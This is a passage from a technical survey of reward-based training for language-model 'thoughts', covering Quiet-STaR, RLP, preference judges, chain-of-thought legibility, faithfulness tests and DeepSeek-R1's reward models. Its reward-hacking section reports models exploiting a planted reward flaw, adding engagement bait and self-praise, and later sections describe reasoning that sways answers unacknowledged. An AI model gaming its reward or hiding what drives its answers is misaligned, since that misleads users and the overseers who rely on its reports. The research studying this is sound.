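Web text can also supply a reward for thoughts, and it is far more plentiful than proofs or marked math problems. The model pauses partway through a passage and writes a thought, and the training software rewards the thought if it makes the real next words more probable. Nobody has to write a question, mark an answer or compare two responses.

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, extended STaR in this way, from questions with known answers to ordinary text.

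### A thought after every token

The team continued training Mistral 7B, an open base model, on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. They took a stretch of 256 tokens from each page and had the model write a short thought, for example 12 tokens long, after each token.

A language model predicts a next token at every position each time it processes a text, so the software can sample the first token of 256 thoughts in one pass. Each later pass adds one token to every thought. Writing all the thoughts this way takes 12 passes, compared with 3,072 steps if they were written one token at a time.

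An attention mask, which controls what each token can use, keeps the thoughts separate. A token in a thought can use only the text before that thought and the earlier tokens of the same thought, so the thought can't copy the words it is supposed to predict.

Two learned markers show where a thought starts and ends. Both begin as the model's internal representation of a long dash, which often signals a pause in ordinary text.

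At first, these interruptions make the model's predictions worse, because it wasn't trained on text broken up this way. A small extra network called the mixing head limits the damage by blending the predictions made before and after the thought. It compares the model's internal states at those two points and sets how much weight the later prediction gets. When the researchers removed the mixing head and used only the predictions made after thoughts, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts and didn't improve on any other task.

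### Calculating one reward

The model writes several thoughts at each position. Let $x$ be the text so far, $X$ the next few words of the real text, and $z_1,\dots,z_K$ the thoughts. The reward for thought $z_j$ is

$$r_j=\log p(X\mid x,z_j)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(X\mid x,z_k)$$

where $p$ is the blended prediction. A thought gets a positive reward if it predicts the real words better than the average thought at that position.

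Suppose the next words have a probability of 0.10 without a thought, and the model writes three thoughts that change it to 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. The table gives the rewards when the mixing head relies entirely on the thoughts and when it gives them a weight of 0.25. (The second case leaves out a step that makes the blended probabilities add up to one.)

| Thought | Probability of the next words | Reward, weight 1 | Reward, weight 0.25 |
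|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | +1.16 | +0.29 |
| B | 0.10 | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.05 | −0.92 | −0.23 |

The mixing head therefore also controls how much the model can learn from a thought. If the weight is zero, even a thought that predicts the next words perfectly gets no reward. This makes training unstable, because a thought's reward depends on a network that is still learning how to use thoughts.

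REINFORCE then makes the rewarded thoughts more probable. Zelikman and colleagues dropped the negative rewards, so in the example only thought A would have an effect. They found this made training more stable, though it may introduce some bias. An ordinary prediction loss on the real text trains the mixing head and keeps the model predicting words well.

They also tried rewarding a thought when it led to a better prediction than the model made without one. This worked well, but comparing several thoughts with each other scored about 0.5 points higher on GSM8K and 3 points higher on CommonsenseQA. Judging thoughts on how much they helped predict more than one word ahead brought similar gains.

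### Results from 2024

The team tested the trained model on both benchmarks without worked examples or further training. It had to answer directly, with only its hidden thoughts to help.

| Training of Mistral 7B | GSM8K (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 36.3 |
| Quiet-STaR on general web text | 8.1 | 42.6 |
| Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9 | 47.2 |

Longer thoughts gave larger gains, although in several runs performance eventually declined as training continued.

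These scores measure how much probability the model gives the right answer relative to the other possible answers, not how often its first choice is correct. If a model gives the right option 40% and each of four others 15%, it scores 0.40 on that question even though its first choice is correct. Raising that 40% to 60% would improve the score without producing another correct choice. Some of the gain may therefore come from greater confidence in answers the model already favoured.

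Visible reasoning made a much bigger difference to math. The untrained model solved 40.6% of a sample of 128 GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps and the researchers took a majority vote over eight attempts. Adding hidden thoughts while it wrote those steps raised this to 47.7%. Because the sample was small, each figure has a standard error of more than four points.

On average, thoughts barely changed how well the model predicted a token. Most words in web text, such as the ending of "the person is running", need little thought. The gains came mainly from a small share of difficult tokens, especially where it helped to recall something like the name of a theorem or the first step of the next part of a proof. If "difficult" means that the model without thoughts predicted the token badly, almost any second prediction would tend to do better on those tokens, so this pattern may exaggerate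 the benefit.

Some of the most useful thoughts were close to guesses at the next words. For instance, before "trickiest for students", the model wrote "in some sense - to be the more difficult". A reward for prediction encourages such thoughts, whether or not they count as reasoning.

### Shorter thoughts, then none

A model that writes a 16-token thought before each word is very slow. In *Fast Quiet-STaR*, Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the benefit with fewer thought tokens. They trained a model with 16-token thoughts, continued training it with 12 and then 8, and removed the thoughts altogether in a last stage.

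They tested Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and two other tests of everyday reasoning, scored the same way as before. The times are how long Mistral took to write 128 tokens after a 256-token prompt.

| Method | Thought tokens | Mistral average (%) | Qwen average (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 32.0 | 48.7 | 3.2 |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 39.2 | 57.5 | 52.7 |
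| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 34.5 | 49.3 | 33.0 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 12 | 43.1 | 55.1 | 40.6 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 41.7 | 53.5 | 33.0 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, final stage | 0 | 41.0 | 54.4 | 3.2 |

Shortening the thoughts in stages worked much better than starting with short ones. With Mistral, the final model kept nearly all of the improvement and was as fast as the original. With Qwen, the original method with 16-token thoughts still scored highest.

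It isn't clear that the final stage transferred what the thoughts had contributed. It samples no thoughts. It trains the model on the real text and gives each word this weight:

$$w=\log p_{\text{direct}}(\text{word})-\log p_{\text{thinking}}(\text{word})$$

The first term comes from the model without thoughts and the second from the 8-token version. Huang and colleagues say this encourages the direct model to match the thinking model's predictions. But if the thinking model gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 and the direct model gives it 0.2, the formula, taken literally, produces a weight of −0.92, and training makes the correct word even less probable. If the software drops negative weights, as Quiet-STaR does, the model learns only from words it already predicts better without thoughts.

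More likely, the earlier stages had already improved the model's direct answers, because the same weights produce both thoughts and predictions. The starting model mattered a great deal. When the team went straight from the 16-token version to the final stage, the four scores averaged 35.8% instead of 41.0%. Testing the 8-token version with its thoughts switched off would show how much the final stage adds.

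### Longer thoughts during pretraining

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, used thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens but rewarded only one randomly chosen position in each document. The model writes 16 thoughts at that position, so it can generate more than 32,000 tokens to get rewards for predicting a single token.

The reward compares the model's prediction after the thought with the prediction of a second copy that doesn't think:

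$$r(z)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},z)-\log \bar p_\phi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the real next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\phi$ denotes the copy's parameters. If the copy gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the thought raises it to 0.5, the reward is $\log 2.5$, or about 0.92. After every training step, the copy moves slightly towards the current model:

$$\phi\leftarrow 0.999\,\phi+0.001\,\theta$$

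Only the tokens of the thought receive a gradient, and there is no ordinary prediction loss.

The paper's main guarantee concerns cross-entropy, the average of minus the log-probability that a model gives to what comes next. For any given context and thought,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t}\big[r(z)\big]=\mathrm{CE}(\text{without thinking})-\mathrm{CE}(\text{after thought }z)$$

where the average is over the ways that real text could continue. A thought therefore has a positive expected reward exactly when it improves prediction relative to the copy. This follows directly from the definition of the reward. It shows that the reward measures what it is meant to measure, not that training will make the model better at math. A second result uses Jensen's inequality to show that the expected reward is a lower bound on the improvement from averaging predictions over all possible thoughts.

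The slow copy turns out not to affect training, at least in the published algorithm. The software subtracts the average reward of the 16 thoughts from each one. The copy's prediction is the same for all 16, so it cancels:

$$r(z_i)-\bar r=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},z_i)-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},z_k)$$

This is the Quiet-STaR reward for a single token, without the mixing head. Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't mention the cancellation, and they report that how fast the copy updates matters, with average scores from 38.8% to 39.5% across four settings. If their code follows the published algorithm, those differences are due to chance, so gaps of less than a point elsewhere in the paper mean little.

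Because thoughts are compared only with each other, training can also make a thought more probable even if it makes prediction worse than not thinking. In the paper's example, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. The last two are above the average of −0.55, so training favours them. This is still the right direction for a model that has to write a thought, but it can't teach the model to skip thinking when thoughts don't help.

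### Benchmark gains from RLP

The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one billion tokens of general pretraining text. A comparison model was trained on the same text with ordinary next-word prediction. All models then received the same further training on worked solutions and on math problems with known answers. The science tests also cover general knowledge. The paper divides the sum of its five math scores by six, so the math averages below are recalculated.

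| Training | Math (%) | Science (%) | Math after further training (%) | Science after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 34.5 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Next-word training | 36.9 | 32.0 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| RLP | 38.1 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 45.7 |

RLP initially led ordinary training by only 1.2 points in math. Its lead in science was much larger, partly because ordinary training lowered the science score. After the further training, RLP still led by 1.7 points in math and 3.0 in science.

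These models read the same amount of text, but RLP also used computation to write thoughts. In a separate test on a dataset of reasoning questions, ordinary training used about 35 times as much text to make up for that extra computation. RLP still averaged 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary training. This is stronger evidence that the method, and not just extra computation, produced the gain. Each RLP step took about 2.25 times as long as an ordinary supervised training step.

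The largest gain came with Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. The team applied RLP to a late checkpoint, using 250 million tokens, and compared the result with the model at the end of its normal pretraining. The average score was 61.3% with RLP and 42.8% without it. After identical further training, the scores were 68.1% and 65.3%, so most of the lead was gone. RLP may largely have taught this model to reason before answering, which the later training would have taught it anyway. On the science tests, averaged over four sampled runs, the model without RLP scored higher after the later training, at 66.9% to 64.8%.

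Thoughts needed to be long. With a limit of 64 tokens in training, the smaller Qwen model's average fell to 11.5%, from 34.0% before any training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it reached 42.2%. Quiet-STaR had found benefits from 8 to 16 tokens, but its thoughts only had to help with the next few words, and its tests didn't require written solutions.

An earlier method, Reinforcement Pre-Training, rewards a thought only if the model then predicts the next token correctly. It also uses another model to select difficult tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared it with RLP on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the same number of rewarded tokens. RLP averaged 42.9%, and Reinforcement Pre-Training averaged 35.7%. A reward based on probability gives the model something to learn even when none of its thoughts leads to the right word.

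*LoopRPT* (2026) applies Reinforcement Pre-Training to looped models, which reason in their internal states instead of in words.

### Likelihood compared with a preference judge

Likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the real text, takes little compute to measure, needs no judge, and can provide many rewards per passage. Quiet-STaR gets rewards at all 256 positions in a passage, while a preference judge gives one verdict on a whole response. RLP shows that generating the thoughts can still take a lot of compute.

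A likelihood reward is also hard to inflate. The real continuation already exists, so a thought can't make it more impressive or longer. A confident thought doesn't get a higher reward on average unless its confidence is justified. Suppose that after "the metal is", the next word is "heated" in 70% of texts and "burned" in the other 30%. After thought A the model predicts these words with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and after thought B with 90% and 10%. The log-likelihood (using natural logs) is 0.25 higher with B when the word is "heated" but 1.10 higher with A when it is "burned", so A is ahead by about 0.15 on average.

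This depends on keeping the size of each difference. B, the overconfident thought, wins 70% of the individual comparisons, so recording only the winner of each would favour it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which RLP leaves out, would have the same effect with two thoughts per position, because every winner would get +1 and every loser −1.

Likelihood rewards a thought for predicting what people wrote, which may not be what anyone wants from a model. If a forum post repeats a common mistake, a thought that anticipates the mistake gets a higher reward than one that works out the truth. The same applies to insults and bad advice. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their method prevents harmful or biased reasoning if it helps prediction. A preference judge can reject a response that contains mistakes, insults or bad advice, although the judge has biases of its own.

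Most of the lessons about credit in preference training apply here too. Nobody checks the reasoning, all the tokens of a thought share one reward, and training can only reinforce thoughts that the model already writes sometimes. The Fast Quiet-STaR results suggest that training with thoughts can also improve the answers a model gives without them.

As with a known answer, the software can calculate the probability of the continuation exactly, so sampling a response adds no noise to the reward. Some noise remains because each document contains only one of the ways the text could have continued. In the example with the metal, the better thought gets the lower reward on most documents.

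A likelihood reward also differs from a preference reward because it depends directly on the thought. Ideal preference training with a penalty on the whole output doesn't change the mix of thoughts behind any particular response. With likelihood, a thought that makes the same words twice as probable gets a reward about 0.69 higher, so training can favour one thought over another even when the text that follows is identical. It favours the more predictive thought, which may not be the sounder one.

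These results are less likely to carry over to planning. Quiet-STaR rewards a thought for helping predict the next few tokens and RLP for just one, while a plan for an email or a poem has to guide hundreds. Both methods take the continuation from the real text, so the model never has to write a full response from its own plan during the reward calculation. The benchmarks for Quiet-STaR, Fast Quiet-STaR and RLP also all had known answers, so they don't show whether people making everyday requests would prefer the trained models' responses.

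### Judging continuations of ordinary text

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) combine the two signals in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They use ordinary documents as prompts but have a stronger model judge the continuations. The original text is only one candidate, so training no longer has to reward a model for reproducing a bad passage.

In the first method, the policy writes 128-token continuations of a passage without writing a thought. The judge compares them with the original text and with another model's rewrite of it. The best candidate becomes the chosen sample and the worst becomes the rejected one. Early in training, the original or the rewrite usually ranks best, and the policy's own continuations start to rank best later. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this method improved factuality by 36.2% and safety by 18.5% relative to ordinary continued pretraining.

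In a second method, a strong model inserts reasoning into pretraining text. The policy learns from these examples, and reinforcement learning with a judge then rewards useful thoughts. This is close to preference training with hidden thoughts, except that the prompts come from documents instead of users.

Using a judge brings back the problem of the judge's biases. Before Tan and colleagues trained their smaller judge, it tended to favor continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the passage. They corrected this by training it on pairs in which another model had deliberately spoiled the original text, so they knew the right verdict.

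## What the trained thoughts contain and what they do

Training changed the length and content of thoughts, even though the judge read only responses and did not score the thoughts directly. Thoughts became shorter under thought preference optimisation and longer in an RLMT run, and RLMT also changed how the model planned.

### Short notes and long drafts

*Thinking LLMs* gives the average length of a thought, in characters, after each round of training with ArmoRM as the judge. The averages are over UltraFeedback prompts that weren't used in training.

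| Thought prompt | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 815 | 605 | 467 | 346 | 314 | −61% |
| Specific | 2,125 | 1,560 | 1,430 | 1,320 | 1,494 | −30% |

By the end of training, the generic thoughts were about 80 tokens long and the specific ones about 370, assuming roughly four characters per token. The specific thoughts, which include a draft and its evaluation, grew again in the last round of training. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote several drafts and evaluations without being told to, which may explain the growth.

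Thoughts were longest for research, art and writing, and shortest for conversation, language, math and general knowledge. The short math thoughts are surprising, since written working usually helps with math. But they fit the model's poor GSM8K scores in answer-only mode, where the model could write out its working only in the thought.

The published examples show several relations between a thought and its response. The Neruda notes mention love, mystery and politics. Love and mystery appear in the poem's opening lines, with shadows like lovers' fingers and rain that whispers secrets, but politics doesn't. Neruda's name in the request might have produced the same poem without any notes. Testing this would require sampling poems with and without them.

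The Chihuahua thought left clearer traces in the response, which repeats the draft's weight and height ranges exactly. The thought's evaluation of the draft also includes a doubt that the Chihuahua is the smallest breed and the idea of mentioning others, but the response names no other breed. A judge that sees only the response can't penalize it for leaving out such a doubt.

In another example, a user asks what soil suits a cactus. The thought contains a claim that the soil must conserve water and a reminder to consider acidity. The response covers acidity but contradicts the claim by recommending soil that drains well.

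A thought can also contain a better answer than the response. When asked for one line of Python that lists the primes up to 200, the model wrote correct code in its thought, then criticised it as inefficient. The response began with different, incorrect code. It then called that code "a terrible idea" and offered a replacement that lists only 2 and 3. Wu and colleagues describe this as getting lost in thought. They chose these examples as illustrations, which don't show how common each pattern is.

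### From outlines to constraints

To see how RLMT changed the content of thoughts, Bhaskar and colleagues compared their best model, the warm-started Llama instruct model after GRPO, with the same model before reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find the differences:

1. For each of WildBench's 1,024 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini read both models' thoughts and listed three to eight traits of the planning in each.
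2. It compared the two sets of traits in batches of 20 prompts and named up to three consistent differences per batch.
3. The team condensed the differences from ten random batches into one list of traits.
4. For every trait and every prompt, GPT-4.1-mini decided which model's thought showed the trait more strongly, or declared a tie.

Before reinforcement learning, the model often began with an outline of sections and subsections, used a checklist to guide the plan, and worked through it in one pass. Afterwards, it tended to list the user's constraints and the relevant subtopics first, then group ideas into themes, and finally plan the details. It also went back to revise earlier parts of the plan, for example to add a cross-reference.

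When a user asked for a thread of tweets, the trained model listed the requirements, planned the order of the tweets, then went through a checklist and noted what to refine. The analysis also associates checklists with the earlier model, so the change is one of degree.

The method is limited because one language model both proposed the traits and scored them, on the same prompts. Its verdicts show which of two thoughts has more of a trait, but not how often either of the models being compared uses it. Longer thoughts also have more room for any trait. Bhaskar and colleagues don't report a check by human readers.

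They find the changes encouraging because good writers often plan this way. That seems reasonable, but a trait that becomes more common in training may just accompany other changes that improved the responses. A better test would be to add a list of constraints to some thoughts, remove it from others, and compare the responses.

### Why the lengths moved in opposite directions

Bhaskar and colleagues report that thoughts grew longer in the Llama base model trained without a warm start. That run differs from thought preference optimisation in many ways, so no single cause stands out.

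With the specific prompt, one round of training cut the average thought on the training prompts from 2,193 to 1,613 characters, while the average response grew from 1,300 to 1,431. The longer responses are evidence against length control as the explanation for the shorter thoughts. Wu and colleagues penalised long responses, which could also have shortened the thoughts if long thoughts tended to come before long responses.

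The thoughts at the start of training are a more likely cause. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's initial thoughts lowered its win rate, and a model whose thoughts make its responses worse can improve by thinking less. The base model in the RLMT run could barely answer, so it may have had more to gain from planning.

This run had no warm start, so a warm start can't explain the growth. Warm-starting probably did affect thought length in the other RLMT models, which had learned to imitate Gemini's detailed plans. The warm-started Llama base model wrote about 260 tokens of thought, fewer than the model with the specific prompt wrote after its thoughts had shrunk. So the two methods didn't end up at opposite extremes of thought length.

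The algorithm could matter too. Some versions of GRPO average the loss over the tokens of each output, which penalizes each token of a long losing output less than each token of a short one. This can lengthen thoughts even when the extra text doesn't help. Training the same model separately with each algorithm, using the same thought prompt and length penalty, would show how much of the difference comes from the algorithm.

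### Thinking models and reward hacking

A policy can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model instead of writing better responses, which researchers call reward hacking. To test whether thinking makes this worse, Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately built a flaw into the reward by adding half a standard deviation whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". They then trained the direct and thinking versions of the warm-started Llama base model. The table shows how many outputs contained the word.

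| Training step | Direct (%) | Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 70 | 19 | 96 |
| 100 | 95 | 96 |

Both models ended up using the word almost every time, but the thinking model learned the trick much sooner. If its thoughts included a plan to use the word, the response would be likely to contain it, which could speed up the learning. The paper doesn't report whether the thoughts mentioned the word. It also gives only one run for each model, and when a model discovers a trick like this may depend partly on luck.

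The team then looked for flaws the ordinary reward model might already have. They compared responses to the AlpacaEval and WildBench prompts before and after GRPO, without the planted word.

| Change during reinforcement learning | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses that end with engagement bait (percentage points) | +17.6 | +23.2 |
| Responses that praise themselves (percentage points) | +11.4 | +21.7 |

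Engagement bait here means ending with a question, such as whether the user would like to hear more. Self-praise includes phrases like "Here is a comprehensive response". Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the direct model exploits surface features, while the thinking model exploits subtler ones.

Both models increased on every measure, so the division isn't that clean. The difference in engagement bait is fairly small and comes from a single pair of models. Self-praise is the stronger case, since it rose almost twice as much in the thinking model. A model that plans to write something comprehensive may then describe its response that way. A different model's plan to make the Chihuahua answer "more engaging" suggests how a thought could also encourage engagement bait.

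### Can people still read the thoughts?

The thoughts in these examples are ordinary English. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 study of 14 models, reported illegible thoughts in models trained with rewards for the final outcome. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and non-English characters into their thoughts, then wrote clear responses. Claude models' thoughts were more legible. Thoughts were harder to read on difficult questions, and larger models tended to write less legible thoughts than smaller models with the same kind of training.

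Cutting off the thoughts at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%. According to the paper, this suggests that the unreadable text contributed to the answers.

At least some of the gibberish probably came from badly configured software. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the R1 experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. R1 made three attempts at each of 100 difficult science questions, and GPT-4o rated how hard the thoughts were to read. The average rating fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no thought scored above 5. The share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. On the questions where the original thoughts had been least legible, that share fell from 78% to 48%.

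The study's author replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. The author still finds the truncation result interesting and thinks, without much confidence, that the results for Qwen models may depend less on which company hosts the models. The truncation result would be hard to interpret even with perfect hosting, because cutting a thought removes everything after the cut, including any clear reasoning.

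Neither Wu and colleagues nor Bhaskar and colleagues measured how legible the thoughts were. Their training was short and constrained by a reference policy, so there is little reason to expect gibberish, but much longer training with a weaker constraint could produce it.

### Does the response depend on the thought?

A response can agree with a thought without depending on it. To test for dependence, researchers can cut the thought short, replace it with other text, or swap in a thought from another prompt, then check whether the response changes.

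*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early set of these tests. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter model tuned on human preferences and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, asked for an answer, and checked whether it matched the answer the model gave after its full reasoning.

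In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The correct answer to one question was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the rewrite changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table gives results for four of the eight tests. Each share of changed answers is an average over the places where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning.

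| Test | Answers changed by cutting (%) | Answers changed by a mistake (%) | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12 | 23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2 | 7 | 96 | 96 |

The same model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions. Answers can also depend on the reasoning without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

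Recent work has refined these tests and found a similar mixture. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with an ellipsis, or added a mistake that implied the opposite answer. It reports that, on its tasks, models often settle on an answer before they reason.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) added hints to the thoughts of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. The researchers collected 100 responses to each of 50 requests, with and without each hint, and counted how often an expected element still appeared. They concluded that a thought can influence the response without the model acknowledging it.

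A test that changes only a small part of a thought can miss this dependence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that altering one step at a time rarely changed the answer, because the model could recover it from the other steps.

Swaps can give more specific evidence, because a thought from another problem should lead to that problem's answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested this on a model that reasons in internal states instead of words. Replacing the state at the start of the thought with one from another problem changed the model's answer in 98.7% of cases and produced the other problem's answer in 90.1%. By the fifth step, a swap produced the other problem's answer only 0.5% of the time, so the early part of a thought may account for nearly all of its effect on the answer.

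### Content or extra computation?

A longer thought also gives the model more computation before it responds, regardless of the thought's content. To separate the effect of computation from that of content, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for the question. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight tests, and on some they lowered it slightly. Rewording the real reasoning left performance about the same. The benefit therefore came from the reasoning's content, not its length or exact wording.

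That model had not been trained to use dots. Wu and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues (2024) suggesting that some models may be able to do hidden computation over such filler text, so the 2023 result may not hold for every model.

For some problems, the content of the reasoning provably matters. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't complete a long series of dependent steps without writing down intermediate results. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that replacing a model's reasoning with text that doesn't depend on what the reasoning said, such as dots, lowers accuracy on "maximally serial" tasks to the highest level possible without written reasoning, no matter how the developer trained the model. Writing an email or a poem probably isn't such a task, so the theorem doesn't show whether the content matters for everyday requests.

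Experiments on less serial tasks need a fair comparison. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene in a situation or do nothing. With no reasoning, the base model almost always intervened, and with truncated reasoning many of its decisions changed. A comparison with neutral filler showed that part of this effect came from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing reasoning. The content of the reasoning still mattered modestly, since restoring its first half moved decisions back towards those made after the full reasoning.

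The same problem affects the RLMT truncation test, in which chat scores fell by about eight points when Bhaskar and colleagues cut thoughts short. A control like the one in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) would help. That paper cuts each thought at a suspicious step, a nearby step and a random step, so every condition includes a truncated thought.

There is also some direct evidence, from before training, that the response depends on the thought. When asked to convert a hexadecimal number to decimal, Llama-3-8B-Instruct set out the right sum in its thought but added it up as 42,125 instead of 42,225, and its response repeated the wrong total. Without a thought, it had answered 2,625, so the thought still brought it much closer to the correct answer.

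None of these tests shows whether preference training improved the thoughts. Swapping thoughts between the models from before and after training would be more useful. If the untrained model wrote better responses after the trained model's thoughts than after its own, the thoughts would have improved. If the trained model wrote equally good responses after the untrained model's thoughts, most of the improvement would be in how it writes responses. The algebra for ideal training predicts this second result when either thought can lead to a good response. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Bhaskar and colleagues report such a swap.

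### Is the reasoning new?

Even if training improves a model's thoughts, the model may have been able to write them before training. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (October 2026), which used a different reward.

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on math problems, using GRPO and a reward for correct final answers. They turned thinking off by putting an empty thought in the prompt, so the models answered straight away. They tested the models on 90 AIME competition problems. The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter model. Its last column gives the range across all three models for length and reflection words.

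| Measure | Thinking off, before training | Thinking off, after training | Thinking on, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 43% | 74% |
| Tokens per response | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Reflection words, such as "wait", per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | 120–130 |

The trained model had started to reason in its visible response, much as it already could when thinking was on. The paper calls this "thinking leakage".

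To test whether the leakage caused the gain, the researchers compared the original model's activations in its two modes on the same text. At each layer, they picked eight directions that captured the main differences. Then, while the trained model solved problems, they replaced its values along those directions with the original model's values for the same tokens, at every layer except the last.

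Replacing the trained model's values along these directions with the original model's lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9%, so the replacement removed 75% of the gain from training. Replacing values along eight random directions had almost no effect, and replacing them along the eight directions in which activations varied most removed 22% of the gain. Conversely, giving the original model the trained model's values produced half of the gain without any training.

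The 75% figure is approximate because each accuracy comes from 180 attempts and has a standard error of three or four points. The replacement also shortened the responses from about 7,000 tokens to 4,200. If the model had learned a new method that it used only in long, reflective responses, the replacement would have removed that method too.

Another experiment makes it less likely that training taught the model a new method. The researchers scaled up the change that training had made to the model's weights, in some cases to three times its size or more. Accuracy rose to at most 72%, below the 74% that the original model reached with thinking on. These models also began to write the marker that closes a thought, although no thought was open and the reward didn't depend on the marker. With the change tripled, the marker appeared in 51% of responses, usually at the point where the original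 model would have ended its thought.

How far this applies to preference training is uncertain. The reward for correct answers favoured leakage because, among responses to the same question, the correct ones looked slightly more like the model's own thinking. A preference judge may not favour such responses. Someone who asks for an email doesn't want to read "wait" halfway through it, so a judge could discourage visible reflection in a direct baseline, but it wouldn't penalise reflection in hidden thoughts, which it doesn't see.

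The starting models also differ. Qwen3 had already learned to think at length, while the Llama and Qwen2.5 models in the preference experiments had no separate thinking mode. Some of them learned one from the warm start, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened habits copied from Gemini. In the runs without a warm start, any existing ability to think had to come from the planning and reasoning in the base model's pretraining text. This would fit Hanna and Corrado's theorem, in which reward leads a policy to think only if it already behaves better in some thought state.

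Being able to reason about math doesn't seem to be enough for chat. Bhaskar and colleagues applied RLMT to OpenThinker2-7B, a Qwen-based model that had already learned long mathematical reasoning. Its average score on three chat benchmarks and one creative writing test rose from 37.4 to 40.5. The Qwen2.5 base model with the ordinary warm start reached 42.4 after RLMT, so the earlier math training gave no advantage. If preference training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, those abilities are probably closer to planning and writing than to solving equations.

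Researchers could fairly easily adapt the leakage experiment by having a reward model score a Qwen3 model's direct responses to everyday requests, then checking whether the higher-scoring responses look more like the Qwen3 model's thinking. That would show whether preference rewards push a model towards its existing thinking mode, as rewards for correct answers do.

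## What developers of deployed models report

Companies that train reasoning models for public use also have to decide whether their judges read the thoughts. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its judge of helpfulness reads only the response, while its judge of harmlessness also reads the thoughts.

### DeepSeek's two reward models

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero on math, coding and logic problems. Software rewarded correct final answers and thoughts placed between the right tags, but no reward depended on what the thoughts contained. DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It also avoided learned reward models on these problems, because the model being trained can exploit their flaws in long training. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its thoughts were hard to read and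 sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

R1 was trained in four stages. It first learned to imitate thousands of examples with conversational thoughts, then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Next it imitated a larger collection that included writing tasks, and a final round of reinforcement learning added preference rewards. One writing example asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The thought in that example includes the choice of an underwater setting, a comparison of two rhyme schemes and a plan for building up to the twist. R1 had therefore imitated plans for poems before any reward model scored the poems it wrote.

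In the final round, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the response, which DeepSeek calls the final summary. DeepSeek wanted to reward usefulness to the user and interfere less with the reasoning. It trained this reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. The company had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, compare each pair four times with the responses in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference.

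The reward model for harmlessness was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scored the reasoning as well as the final response, because the reasoning can contain harmful or biased content.

Each general request received a score from only one of these reward models. Under ideal training, the helpfulness score alone would not change the mix of thoughts that lead to a particular poem. For a dangerous request, a refusal that follows a harmless thought can score higher than the same refusal after a thought full of working instructions. Training can then change which thoughts lead to the refusal, and it may also change thoughts about poems because the same weights produce both.

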